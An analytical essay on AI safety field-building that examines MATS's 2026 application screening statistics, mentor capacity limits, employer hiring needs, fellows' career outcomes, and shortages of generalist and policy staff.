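Cohort 10, in summer 2026, was the first for which MATS reviewed all applications centrally. Before that, each stream (a mentor or small team with its own research topic) mostly read its own. Applicants first described their background and motivation, and a language model rejected those who clearly fell short. A language model then graded the rest against written criteria. For people interested in empirical research, about three-quarters of the total, MATS combined the grades into one composite score:

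composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical grade, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. MATS also multiplied the research grade by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. Scores ran from 0 to 4. A biologist with the top research grade would get 1.2 points for it, while a machine learning researcher would get 2. The average score among people who reached the streams was 2.46, so losing 0.8 points could easily keep someone out. The rule disadvantages the able people from other fields whom supporters of broad outreach hope to find, though it may still be sensible for a programme that lasts only a few months.

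High scorers then applied to particular streams, and each stream ranked the people it would take. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these totals:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first language-model screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, an interview or other serious attention | 519 | 23.6% |
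| Made at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Elsewhere MATS says that about 600 people reached the streams, probably counting only the empirical applicants (638 in the table's breakdown). Of the 126 people who received offers, 108 accepted.

The first screen removed 212 applicants, and the composite score removed 1,187. No stream seems to have looked at the 212, and we can't tell from the data whether any of them were good researchers.

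The language model also advised the streams, recommending whether to advance or reject the applicant in each of 9,143 pairings of an applicant with a stream. According to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, it had recommended advancing 97.7% of the people whom streams went on to rank. But it recommended advancing 91% of all the pairings, so picking nine in ten at random would have done almost as well. Its strongest recommendation, "strong advance", was more useful, covering 23% of all the pairings but 47% of those that streams ranked. The streams could see the advice before they chose, which may explain some of the agreement.

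### How well the composite score sorts people

MATS judges the score by its AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. In MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the AUC is 0.82 for all 1,683 empirical applicants. That figure overstates the score's accuracy, because MATS used the score to decide who reached the streams, and people who never reached a stream could not appear on its list. Among the 791 who applied to streams, the AUC is 0.68. A Stanford student project by Sood found a similar result in commercial hiring, where the best language-model method predicted which candidates would move forward to interviews with an AUC of 0.685. Professional recruiters had already screened those candidates too.

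| Composite score | Empirical applicants | Reached the streams | Made a ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 16% | 0.9% |
| Second fifth | 337 | 30% | 2.7% |
| Middle fifth | 337 | 31% | 3.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 335 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Highest fifth | 338 | 99.7% | 28.7% |

The score clearly separates the top from the bottom but is much less effective at separating people near the top, since streams passed over 71% of the highest fifth. Of the 147 people on the lists, 50 came from the lower four-fifths, although only about a third of the applicants in that group reached the streams.

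Once streams have chosen their favourites, the composite score barely predicts how they rank them. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams that ranked at least five people. The correlation between a stream's ranking and the composite averaged about 0.15 and ranged from −0.60 to +0.88. MATS takes the range as a sign that streams look for different things. That may be true, but most streams ranked ten people or fewer, and chance alone would produce a range about that wide.

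### What mentors thought of the people they got

All of this measures how well one set of selectors agrees with another, but not whether the people they chose did good research. Mentors rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested how much of the variation in those ratings the application data could explain, and MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* did the same for CodeSignal, a commercial coding test.

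| | Cohort 7 | Cohort 8 | Cohort 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows in the main calculation | 57 | 67 | 55 |
| Variance in ratings that application data explained | 8% | 34% | 26% |
| Variance that random numbers would explain on average | 9% | 14% | 17% |
| Coding test: AUC for admission | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Coding test: correlation with mentors' ratings | −0.11 | −0.18 | +0.02 |

MATS sums up the second row as "less than 25%", which is true of only one cohort. The third row is a rough correction for overfitting. With so few fellows, a statistical model will fit some of the noise, and more of it as inputs are added. MATS appears to have used five inputs for cohort 7 and nine for the other two. The result for cohort 7 is no better than chance. After the usual adjustment for the number of inputs, about 23% remains for cohort 8 and 12% for cohort 9, which correspond to a selection validity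 (the correlation between the selection score and later performance) of roughly 0.5 and 0.35.

None of this tests the composite score from cohort 10, whose fellows had no ratings yet. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* comes closest. A language model sorted the skills on old CVs into three levels of expertise, and the counts at each level explained about 5% and 6% of the variance in ratings for cohorts 8 and 9, roughly what random numbers would explain. Marks that human reviewers gave in the earlier centralized review explained 16% and 18%. MATS calls the comparison unfair because the sorting was only the first step of the cohort 10 method.

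The one outside check on the composite came from a joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream, which had its own five-hour take-home test in research engineering. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and test scores for the 87 people who completed the test. The margin of error runs from −0.17 to 0.26, so a weak link is still possible.

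Mentors' ratings also have problems. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single general impression accounts for 60–69% of the variation across the four ratings. Mentors who like a fellow's experiments apparently also rate the fellow's knowledge of AI safety highly. The mentors had also chosen the fellows they rated.

Mentors have rated successive cohorts about the same. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average ratings of 7.2 out of 10 in cohort 6, 7.3 in cohort 7, 7.2 in cohort 8 and 7.5 in cohort 9. These ratings are weak evidence that more applicants do not bring better fellows, because the number of fellows with ratings stayed between about 7% and 9% of completed applications in all four cohorts. The selectors were not any choosier, so the selection formula predicts almost no change. Mentors may also expect more each year and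 so give better fellows the same ratings.

The ratings also cannot settle a dispute about quality at MATS. One critic thinks the typical fellow has become worse with each recent cohort, and claims that half of them could not explain why AI might threaten human existence. A MATS staff member disputed the claim, saying that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently risen. The table shows at most a slight rise, with a dip in cohort 8. The critic's explanation is that more mentors now want people who are simply good at machine learning. If so, ratings could rise while fellows' understanding of the wider problem got worse. Average ratings for knowledge of AI safety by cohort would help test this, but MATS has not published them.

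### Why fellows' results understate the screen

Mentors rate only the people MATS admitted, who had similar, high scores. This narrow range makes any link between scores and performance harder to see, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. Height, for example, predicts basketball performance much better in the general population than among professionals, who are nearly all tall.

If selectors chose people strictly by the score in question, the correlation for the whole pool would be

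r(pool) = r × u / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

where r is the correlation among fellows and u is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among fellows. Suppose r is 0.35. If the applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out as the fellows', the validity for the whole pool is 0.49. If MATS had simply taken the top 5.7% by score, u would be about 2.6 and the validity 0.70. Its real selection was looser than that, so the answer is probably somewhere in between.

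This correction would make little difference to the coding test's result, because multiplying a correlation near zero leaves it near zero. But the formula does not hold when selectors also weigh other things. Suppose research needs coding and judgement in equal parts, each marked out of five, and a programme admits people whose marks add up to eight. One fellow has 5 for coding and 3 for judgement, another has 4 and 4, and a third has 3 and 5. All three do equally good work, so the coding mark predicts nothing among fellows, even though an applicant with 1 for coding would have done much worse.

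MATS calls the coding result a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. Less weight seems right, since very high coding scores evidently bring no extra benefit. Ratings of fellows can't show whether a very low score should still rule someone out. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who got in with 435 out of 600 on a different coding test, which seemed to be near the bottom of the scores that applicants had posted online.

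Medicine has the same difficulty. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues compared the application records of new doctors in five emergency medicine programmes with their performance on the job and, according to the title, found a lack of correlation. They too could assess only doctors the programmes had already chosen. MATS could get round the problem by giving a few places in each cohort to applicants chosen at random from those just below the cutoff, without telling the mentors who they were.

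### Referees, publications and second attempts

Credentials that help applicants get in are not always associated with better ratings later. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that in cohort 10, streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those without one. For academic machine learning referees, the figures were 11.3% and 7.1%. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compared mentors' ratings of fellows in cohort 9. Fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.65 out of 10, against 7.31 for the rest, but having such a referee did not help predict ratings once reviewers' marks were taken into account. Fellows with an academic machine learning referee averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for the rest. With only 86 fellows, either gap could be due to chance.

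The preference for insiders' references puts people reached by public outreach at a disadvantage, because someone who learned about AI safety from YouTube usually can't find a referee in the field as easily as a student who has been on a retreat with researchers.

A publication record is the best-supported signal for choosing among applicants. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, application data predicted which fellows would later publish, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78. For the two most recent cohorts, the reviewers' mark for past publications contributed most to the predictions. MATS tested the predictions on the same small groups it had used to make them, so the true figures are probably lower.

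MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that streams ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants and 6.2% of the 1,633 first-time applicants. MATS attributes most of this gap to the early stages, but its figures for the empirical track suggest that the later stages mattered too. Returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely to reach the streams and, once there, about 1.8 times as likely to be ranked (25.9% against 14.6%). They may have improved in the meantime or learned how to fill in the form, or the weaker ones may have given up.

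### What a longer queue costs, and who gets lost in it

The screen is good at finding people who have little chance but much weaker at choosing among the rest, so doubling the pool improves the fellows only modestly. If the screen could not tell the rest apart at all, doubling the pool would halve each good applicant's chance of a place without improving the fellows.

The drawback is the time selection takes. The 46 streams in cohort 10 each received about 200 applications and ranked five or six people. At ten minutes an application, each stream would spend about 33 hours reading. Applicants together spend far more. The autumn 2026 fellow spent 35 to 40 hours applying and thought 24 would have been enough, including 2 for the first form, 4 for tests and 12 for essays to the streams. At that pace, cohort 10 applicants would have spent about 17,000 hours, or nearly 140 for every offer. Applying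 to three to five streams, as that fellow advises, would cut much of the reading and writing, since people in cohort 10 applied to almost nine on average.

Some applicants also use a language model to write their answers. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that detection software flagged at least one answer as AI-written for 37% of the applicants it could check. Such software makes mistakes, especially with people who write in a second language. In a test of research judgement, MATS labelled 24 of 393 people as having cheated with AI tools, and their average score was as high as that of the best honest group. Having more applicants makes this kind of checking harder.

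Supporters of targeted recruitment can argue that they learn more about a person over a term or a workshop than from an application form. The best evidence for this in the MATS data comes from 23 people in the cohort 10 pool whom Neel Nanda had trained. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, the composite score rejected 14 of them, but eight of those 14 still made a ranked list, as did five of the nine who passed. The score therefore made almost no difference to their chances. But Nanda runs his own selection alongside the main one, and if he was the mentor who ranked them, the numbers show only that he liked the people he had trained. MATS also advanced 14 applicants through a special route for people with coding scores in the top tenth. Their composites were about average for people who reached the streams (2.55 against 2.46). Streams ranked five of the 14 (36%),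 compared with 19% of all the empirical applicants who got that far, though with so few people the difference could easily be luck.

Supporters of broad outreach can point out that the autumn 2026 fellow, who joined a stream run by OpenAI's safety team, had no machine learning on their CV and had not attended a famous university. Eight of the nine streams rejected this person, as did two other fellowships. Mentors often disagree about the same applicant. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes its author's interviews with twelve mentors in cohort 6, which led to offers from five.

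That disagreement makes persistence valuable. If an able person has a one in five chance at each of three programmes, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one offer is 49%. Real decisions are not fully independent, so the true figure is lower. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* criticises many organisations for sending everyone the same rejection letter, including the "near misses" they had no room for. MATS had 63 people on its waiting list for cohort 10, and hundreds more had got as far as a stream. Telling them how close they had come would take little effort and might persuade them to try again. It would probably be most helpful to people who found the field on their own. Gabriel Wu had friends at Harvard who reminded him to apply for things, but someone who came in through a video may have nobody to do that.

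## Mentors, jobs and standards as limits on growth

Selected applicants still need someone to teach them research. In the summer 2026 cohort, MATS gives each fellow 12 weeks with a mentor, a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing and a research manager. A funder can double the stipends within a year, but doubling the number of mentors takes longer because most people need years of research experience before they can guide someone else's research.

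### How many newcomers a mentor can teach

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work. They described a field with many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors well, so some organisations grow slowly even when they have money to hire.

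More applicants may not help much, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 researchers each supervise three newcomers at a time, newcomers need three years of supervision, and half of them become mentors themselves. The 100 mentors would produce 50 new ones in a year, for a total of 150, whether 300 people applied or 30,000. If each mentor took on a fourth newcomer and the extra load cut the share who become mentors from a half to a third, the total would be only about 144.

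A larger pool does let mentors choose better. If that raised the share who succeed to 60%, there would be 160 mentors after a year. Bringing in 20 experienced researchers from other fields would give 170. This is one of the better arguments for approaching professors directly, provided they know enough about the safety problems to supervise work on them.

According to MATS's own figures in *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025), applications from would-be mentors grow 2.2-fold a year and those from would-be fellows 1.8-fold, but the amount of research talent MATS deploys grows only 1.25-fold. Over three years, those rates would multiply fellowship applications by almost six and deployed researchers by about two. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Plenty of people now offer to mentor, so the shortage is either of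 mentors whom MATS's selection committee rates highly or of the money and staff to support more of them.

MATS had hoped to add more mentors and fellows in its winter 2024–25 programme, which took only 77 fellows. More mentors also had three to five fellows that winter. In another cohort, according to Filan's *MATS mentor selection*, the median fellow had shared a mentor with just one other person.

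Research managers can take over some of a mentor's work, such as planning projects and noticing when a fellow is stuck. After the winter 2023–24 programme, the median mentor told MATS that this help had let them accomplish 10% more. At that rate, a mentor with three fellows could take on about a third of another one, which helps but does not remove the limit. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) notes that project managers and executive coaches can do the job without being great researchers, but that most people drawn to AI safety want to do research themselves. The shortage is not new. A comment on *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, MATS's 2024 study of employers, quotes an Anthropic research team that expected management capacity to limit its growth.

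### What employers want

In late April 2026 a field-builder reviewed about three years of published material on hiring in AI safety. The reviewer expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships during 2026. Many programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, according to the reviewer's unpublished count, yet many also left places unfilled. The reviewer concluded that the field trains young researchers well but lacks senior ones, especially research managers, and that new training programmes should mostly aim at experienced people or at particular gaps. The reviewer also warned that many of the sources were outdated or unreliable.

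Employers have given similar answers elsewhere. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that managers wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. In a survey reported by Barnes (2025) in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, people running leading organisations had most trouble finding potential chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI, a list that does not include junior technical researchers.

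Barnes is more encouraging than Teichman about how much experience is needed. Several of the 38 said that one to three years of relevant work, plus a course or fellowship, could be enough. But they excluded technical AI research from that advice, so the two accounts mostly describe different jobs. 80,000 Hours, BlueDot and MATS all advise or train people who want to enter the field, and they probably heard most from employers they already knew.

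Managers told Teichman that they relied on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a researcher they trusted, because a bad hire uses up scarce supervision. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since professors tend to call all their students brilliant. Teichman suggests that mentors give each departing fellow a standard evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. These evaluations may be less informative than employers hope, because the separate ratings that MATS mentors already give mostly reflect one general impression.

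Some managers thought a three-month project was too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

This caution may also keep out the senior people employers say they need. In interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety, one described an eight-stage, eight-month hiring process for a job managing a small team. A hiring manager in the same interviews routinely saw at least 20 candidates a round who looked qualified. The 18 were still trying to enter the field, and people who had moved into it easily might have described hiring differently. But if a post stays empty for eight months while 20 plausible candidates wait, the organisation is short of both talent and confidence in its own judgement.

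### Where fellows go

Finding a first job can be hard even after a selective programme. In 2024, 36 MATS fellows stayed for a four-month extension, and about five months after it ended, 18 of them answered follow-up questions. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work and three had no job. The MATS account says that almost all had hoped to join an existing safety organisation, but six were doing independent research and four were studying for doctorates. It found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and did so, though one person took a technical job outside safety at such a company.

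The 11 are 61% of the fellows who answered. If none of the 18 who did not answer worked full time on AI safety, the share of all fellows would be 31%, and if all of them did, it would be 81%.

MATS's usual figure is higher. In its 2026 call for applicants, MATS says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly on AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded a startup in the field. Its alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 adds little support, because MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to be among the 123 who replied. In the results for 18 people from the latest group, 94% are listed at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company, so the two categories must overlap almost completely or measure something other than a person's main job. Some of these people can hardly have left MATS, because their cohort only began in summer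 2025.

A broader dataset covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS and programmes in AI governance and journalism. Its compiler also found about 80% working in AI safety, but called the result directional. The compiler used AI tools to extract career details and decided who counted by personal judgement, without a formal definition. A third of the 647 came from MATS, so the two 80% figures are not independent. Some people were still in a programme, and 72 (11%) had gone on to a second fellowship. Someone who moves between temporary programmes could count as having stayed in the field without ever finding a job there.

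Even if 80% of earlier fellows stayed in the field, that share may not hold for the much larger number in 2026. If 80% of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows stayed, 1,600 to 2,000 people would need work in a field that 80,000 Hours estimated at just over 1,000 people in 2025. Fewer would actually need jobs, because some fellows go back to university and about one in eight in the dataset had already done another fellowship. In September 2025 Barnes counted more than 300 AI safety openings on the 80,000 Hours job board. If a typical opening lasts two months, there would be about 1,800 a year, but many of those jobs require experience that new fellows lack. Retention will probably fall unless organisations hire much faster.

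Kidd's answer is to encourage more founders, since new organisations create jobs. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. But Neel Nanda, replying to Kidd, generally recommended founding an organisation only after gaining experience in AI safety, because founders have to make hard judgements without a mentor. If he is right, most good founders will come from the same small group of experienced people who are needed as mentors.

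A high retention rate also doesn't show what happens to the people a programme turns away. If 80% of the 108 people who took up places at MATS in summer 2026 stay in the field, the fellowship will have supplied 86 researchers. If only 5% of the other 2,095 applicants find a way in without MATS, they will add 105. The rejected group could therefore supply more researchers than the fellowship, despite its much lower conversion rate. About a quarter of that year's applicants had applied to MATS before, so many rejected applicants do persist.

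MATS could estimate how much the fellowship adds, without running a new experiment, by following the 63 people on its waiting list. Suppose that two years later 80% of the fellows work in AI safety, compared with 55% of the people on the list who never got a place. The fellowship's effect would then be at most about 25 percentage points, because the fellows were somewhat stronger candidates. The groups are probably large enough to detect a gap of that size.

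### Does fast growth lower standards?

Even with enough mentors and jobs, some people in the field would oppose growing quickly. A 2022 memo argued against mass movement-building on the grounds that it would dilute quality. Kidd says he does not understand this worry. He argues that selective programmes and grantmakers can keep their standards whoever applies, and that a larger field could do more good even if its average quality were lower. He adds that leading AI companies have meanwhile grown two- or threefold a year. Kidd says his essay contains many "hot takes" and acknowledges that, as a field-builder, he has a conflict of interest.

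Oliver Habryka of LessWrong replied that rejected people stay around. Some come to believe that the field owes them money or a place, and learn to look like whatever the selectors want. Applications, references and forum posts then become less informative, and honest candidates become harder to identify. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades. On this account, the acceptance rate would fall as more people try to game the process, so MATS's low rate does not prove that quality is rising.

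Kidd answered that rejected applicants had not put much pressure on him to lower the bar. That is one person's impression, and applicants who succeed in gaming the process do not complain about it. Habryka did not say how many people had gamed it. Selectors could look for gaming by checking whether application scores become less closely linked to later work as the pool grows. MATS's results for cohorts 7 to 9 show no steady weakening of that link, but they cover fewer than 70 fellows per cohort.

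Habryka and Kidd also disagreed about whether the typical MATS fellow was getting worse. Kidd cited coding scores and job placements as evidence that technical ability had risen, along with mentors' ratings, which have barely moved. But placements could rise because companies were hiring more. Habryka's main complaint was that fellows knew too little about why AI might be dangerous, which neither coding scores nor placements measure.

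Kidd then compared MATS with SPAR, the remote programme. SPAR had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, three times as many as MATS, and Kidd said he would bet that its participants had much less research impact on average. Habryka agreed but said this didn't answer his argument, since he had never claimed that selection was useless. In a field short of mentors, impact per mentor hour is a better measure than impact per participant. If each SPAR participant achieved a third as much, the two programmes would achieve the same in total, and the better one would be whichever used fewer mentor hours. Kidd suggested following the participants of several programmes over time, but nobody seems to have done it.

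A former fellow who attended cohorts 4 and 8 thought that quality had slipped slightly, and that cohort 4 had more very impressive people but also more very incompetent ones. Another commenter suggested that the first cohorts drew on a backlog of people who had cared about AI safety for years, which then ran out. If so, keeping the programme small would only have delayed the change. Average quality can also rise while the number of exceptional people falls, which matters a great deal if a few researchers do most of the important work.

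Others worried about how newcomers learn a field's habits. One commenter cited "Eternal September", early internet users' name for the time when newcomers began joining discussion groups too fast to learn the local customs. If nobody leaves, a field that grows 25% in a year has one newcomer for every four existing members. One that grows 80%, as fast as MATS's applications, has four newcomers for every five. Growth in jobs has so far been closer to the slower rate, at least by Kidd's figure for MATS, so the shortage of places may have protected the culture. However, applicants who never get a place still join student groups and online forums, and the commenter feared that weaker discussion there would hold back people who later reach a fellowship.

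The evidence that programmes reward papers is clearer. MATS advertises more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations. In its account of the 2024 extension, it recommends that fellows plan projects around conference deadlines, and in its analysis of applications, it recommends keeping reviewers' marks for past publications. One mentor wrote that even when mentors want fellows to think carefully, a visible result does more for the fellow's career. Most projects at a recent MATS poster session struck him as shallow. He spent most of his own three-month internship in 2017 sitting and thinking about AI safety, and produced only some blog posts. Whether pressure to publish has made the research worse is a matter of judgement, and papers also let people outside the field check the work.

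The last concern is that growth attracts people who mainly want a well-paid job at an AI company. Kidd estimates that about 2% of MATS alumni, or around nine of 446, work on making AI more capable at the leading companies. In the dataset of nine fellowships, about 4.5% of people worked at such companies but outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. Both shares are small, though some people may have changed jobs since. Another 22% of MATS alumni do safety work at for-profit companies. Habryka thinks much such work helps the companies and does little for safety, so he would count many of these alumni as losses, while Kidd counts them as successes.

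Another commenter had helped run recruitment workshops from 2018 to 2020. The participant he saw change most clearly arrived uninterested in AI safety, left persuaded, and a few months later took a job at OpenAI improving its models. He still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

### If AI systems do the junior work

Several organisations told Teichman that they expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution, such as writing code and running experiments, within two to five years. Some teams at leading AI companies said AI tools had completely changed how they worked in three years. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they noticed when the code was badly designed, while juniors more often accepted it and someone had to rewrite it later. Employers at the time mostly wanted what MATS calls Iterators, who develop existing lines of research through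 experiments, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who define new lines, to become more valuable within two years.

These are forecasts from 23 interviews, and AI systems have improved since then. When a reader asked how well MATS's similar 2024 study had held up, Teichman said that MATS had not formally checked, though he thought the study's broad categories were still sound. The April 2026 review also forecasts lower demand for juniors, but it relies partly on Teichman.

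By contrast, Kairos now expects the strongest newcomers to make a difference within months instead of years. AI tools may be one reason, since they let someone with good judgement but little engineering experience test an idea sooner, but Kairos did not measure this. The same tools could easily help a few people contribute sooner while leaving many others with no way to contribute.

If organisations stop hiring juniors, they will also stop training future mentors. In the earlier example, the pool of 100 mentors would not grow, and it would shrink as people left. Any one organisation can save money by letting others do the training, so philanthropic funders may have to keep paying for fellowships after employers no longer want the fellows' immediate output.

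A student who sees a video in autumn 2026 and starts a four-year degree will look for work in 2030, near the end of the period in which Teichman's interviewees expected junior jobs to shrink. Recruits who already do research are less exposed to that decline. Broad outreach can reach them too. Several of the professionals and organisers interviewed about career changes said that public discussion of AI risk was now reaching experienced people outside the field.

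Job advertisements could show whether the change has begun. For each quarter since 2024, 80,000 Hours could count the technical openings on its board that asked for less than two years' experience. It would need to count the big AI companies separately because their advertisements may show only part of their hiring. Teichman found that these companies rely heavily on their own staff to fill the jobs that turn safety research into products.

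## Policy staff, operations staff and public support

A video that brings in no researchers may still reach an accountant who later runs a research institute's finances, a lawyer who helps a Senate committee write a bill, or a voter who asks a candidate about AI. A funder who wants only research may count only researchers, but these people can affect research too. Suppose an institute has to delay three research posts for a year because it has no head of operations. Outreach that helped it fill that job a year sooner would add three researcher-years of work, but would not show up in a count of new researchers.

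### Operations and programme staff

In AI safety, a generalist is someone who does operations, programme management, communications or similar work rather than research. In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that organisations now find generalists harder to hire than researchers. They wrote that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a generalist vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five have the ability, commitment and knowledge of the field that the job needs. They counted about 300 places a year in non-research fellowships, a small fraction of the number in research fellowships, and some of the 300 go to journalists, startup founders and people heading for government.

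Kairos and Constellation were advertising their own programme for generalists, the Generator Residency, and did not name the organisations behind their hiring figures. The April 2026 review of hiring in AI safety also found that generalist vacancies draw hundreds of applicants and that almost none meet the required standard. The reviewer called this evidence anecdotal and relied heavily on material from a few organisations, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

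The review offers a plausible reason for the shortage. Newcomers use fellowships to learn about the field, meet employers and prove their commitment, but most fellowships select for research skill. Good programme managers therefore rarely get in and have to rely on personal connections to find a first job. For senior posts such as head of operations or chief of staff, employers mostly see committed juniors, or experienced people who don't share the organisation's aims. A few programmes now recruit people for skills other than research. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* welcomed people with experience in operations, events, fundraising and communications, and the first Generator Residency brought 27 generalists to Berkeley that summer.

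On 17 June 2026, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) listed 69 open posts of all kinds at eight AI safety organisations. Only 6%, about four posts, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. The count covers only organisations whose hiring systems publish machine-readable vacancies.

Mass outreach does reach people who want this work. In late 2025 YouTube recommended the 80,000 Hours video on AI 2027 to a freelance web designer who was worried about what AI was doing to her trade. According to *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026), she then read more, took an introductory course on effective altruism, volunteered for two AI safety projects, and went to a conference. By June 2026 she had redesigned one project's website and nearly finished her work for the other, and she had promising leads but no paid contract. A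 count of placements would not yet include her, although two projects got professional design work because she watched the video.

Someone who works in communications and would like to join the field commented that if demand for generalists were really huge, nobody would need months of unpaid work to get a job. Ben West, who hires for these roles, replied that he finds it hard to advertise for very skilled generalists. The word "senior" discourages talented young people, and asking for experience in the same job excludes others who could do it well. He can ask people he trusts for names, but then he hires only from his own circle.

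Broad outreach also gives employers more applications to read. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an interview study, reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. At five minutes each, one person would need about 56 hours to read them. A popular video that doubled the number of applications would probably help the organisation only if some of the new applicants knew more about the field than the video had told them.

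The best evidence on whether suitable people exist comes from a resident in the Generator programme who tried to match experienced operations staff with jobs. Her rough survey in mid-July found that employers had filled only seven of 27 senior operations vacancies over the previous six months. Many of the searches had lasted at least four months and drawn high hundreds of applicants. About half of the seven successful searches were closed to outside applicants.

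She first assumed that the field lacked experienced people who understood it. She changed her mind after speaking to about 100 people, around 40% of whom had more than ten years' experience. Many seemed capable and committed, and most of those trying to change careers had discovered AI safety within the past six months. Some employers had rejected them at the first stage without explanation, and others had rejected them at the final stage for not fitting the culture.

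However, she judged these people mostly from conversations, and they had either sought her out or come through networks she knew. Her roughly 60 referrals had led to few offers, though she had made the first only two weeks earlier. Conversations and CVs can also mislead. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes one organisation that found candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

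The value of outreach also depends on how quickly experienced outsiders can learn the field. Kairos and Constellation think that specialists in finance or law can start without knowing much about AI safety, but that programme managers need to understand the field well to notice opportunities. If so, new viewers need a course or a residency before they are much use to an employer. In separate interviews, several people who hire for AI safety organisations said that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks, while professional judgement takes years to acquire. If they are right, an employer who has spent four months looking for the perfect candidate would have done better to hire an experienced outsider and spend six weeks teaching them.

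Grantmaking has a similar problem. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide decide where AI safety money goes, and that they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They sometimes miss good projects because they don't have time to look at them. Some advisers think grantmakers need many years of experience, while people already in the job say juniors can learn the work. Broad outreach would supply juniors more easily than it would supply people with years in the field.

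### Policy staff

Someone who works on AI policy needs to know how a government makes decisions, which agency is responsible for what, and when to accept a partial win. Technical knowledge helps, because officials may have to judge whether a proposed test of an AI system would detect anything. The April 2026 review found signs of strong demand for people who combine technical and policy skills, and for experienced political operators. It described its findings on policy as its least certain, because employers have published very little about their needs.

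Policy jobs also exclude people for reasons unrelated to ability. People usually have to live in Washington to work on American policy and in Brussels to work on EU policy. Some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* offered $18,000 and a desk in Washington, but only to people who already had the right to work in the United States.

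An invented example shows how work eligibility, location and experience favour targeted recruitment. Suppose a video makes 1,000 people around the world want to work on AI policy in Washington. If 45% can legally work in the US, a third of those would move to Washington, and a fifth of those have useful experience, 30 candidates remain. An organiser might instead interest 100 people at a Washington law school. If 90% can work in the country, 90% of those would stay in the city, and 40% of those have useful experience, about 32 candidates remain, from a tenth as many people.

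The reviewer found roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy and governance work, and guessed that several hundred people finish them each year. At least a few of these programmes had many applicants but still left places empty, according to the reviewer's unpublished research. Perhaps few applicants met basic requirements such as citizenship or experience, or the selectors set the bar too high or failed to recognise good candidates.

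The fellowships vary in how closely they are tied to AI safety. The Horizon Fellowship places experts in AI, biotechnology and other technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. It had placed more than 80 people since 2022 and was preparing its largest cohort, of 35, for 2026, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement. TechCongress covers a wider range of technology policy, and its *Where They're Serving* listed 15 new fellows in House and Senate offices. TechCongress now also counts journalists, geneticists and economists as technologists.

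Horizon's programmes also recruit through university careers offices, without relying on popular videos or personal invitations. Binghamton University, a public university in New York State, advertised the fellowship to its students in *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026). The University of Wisconsin's La Follette School of Public Affairs advertised a separate programme in *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026). The accelerator was meant for people in mid-career, including policy professionals who had only recently become interested in AI. These professionals already have the political knowledge that takes longest to learn, and may need only a few months to study AI.

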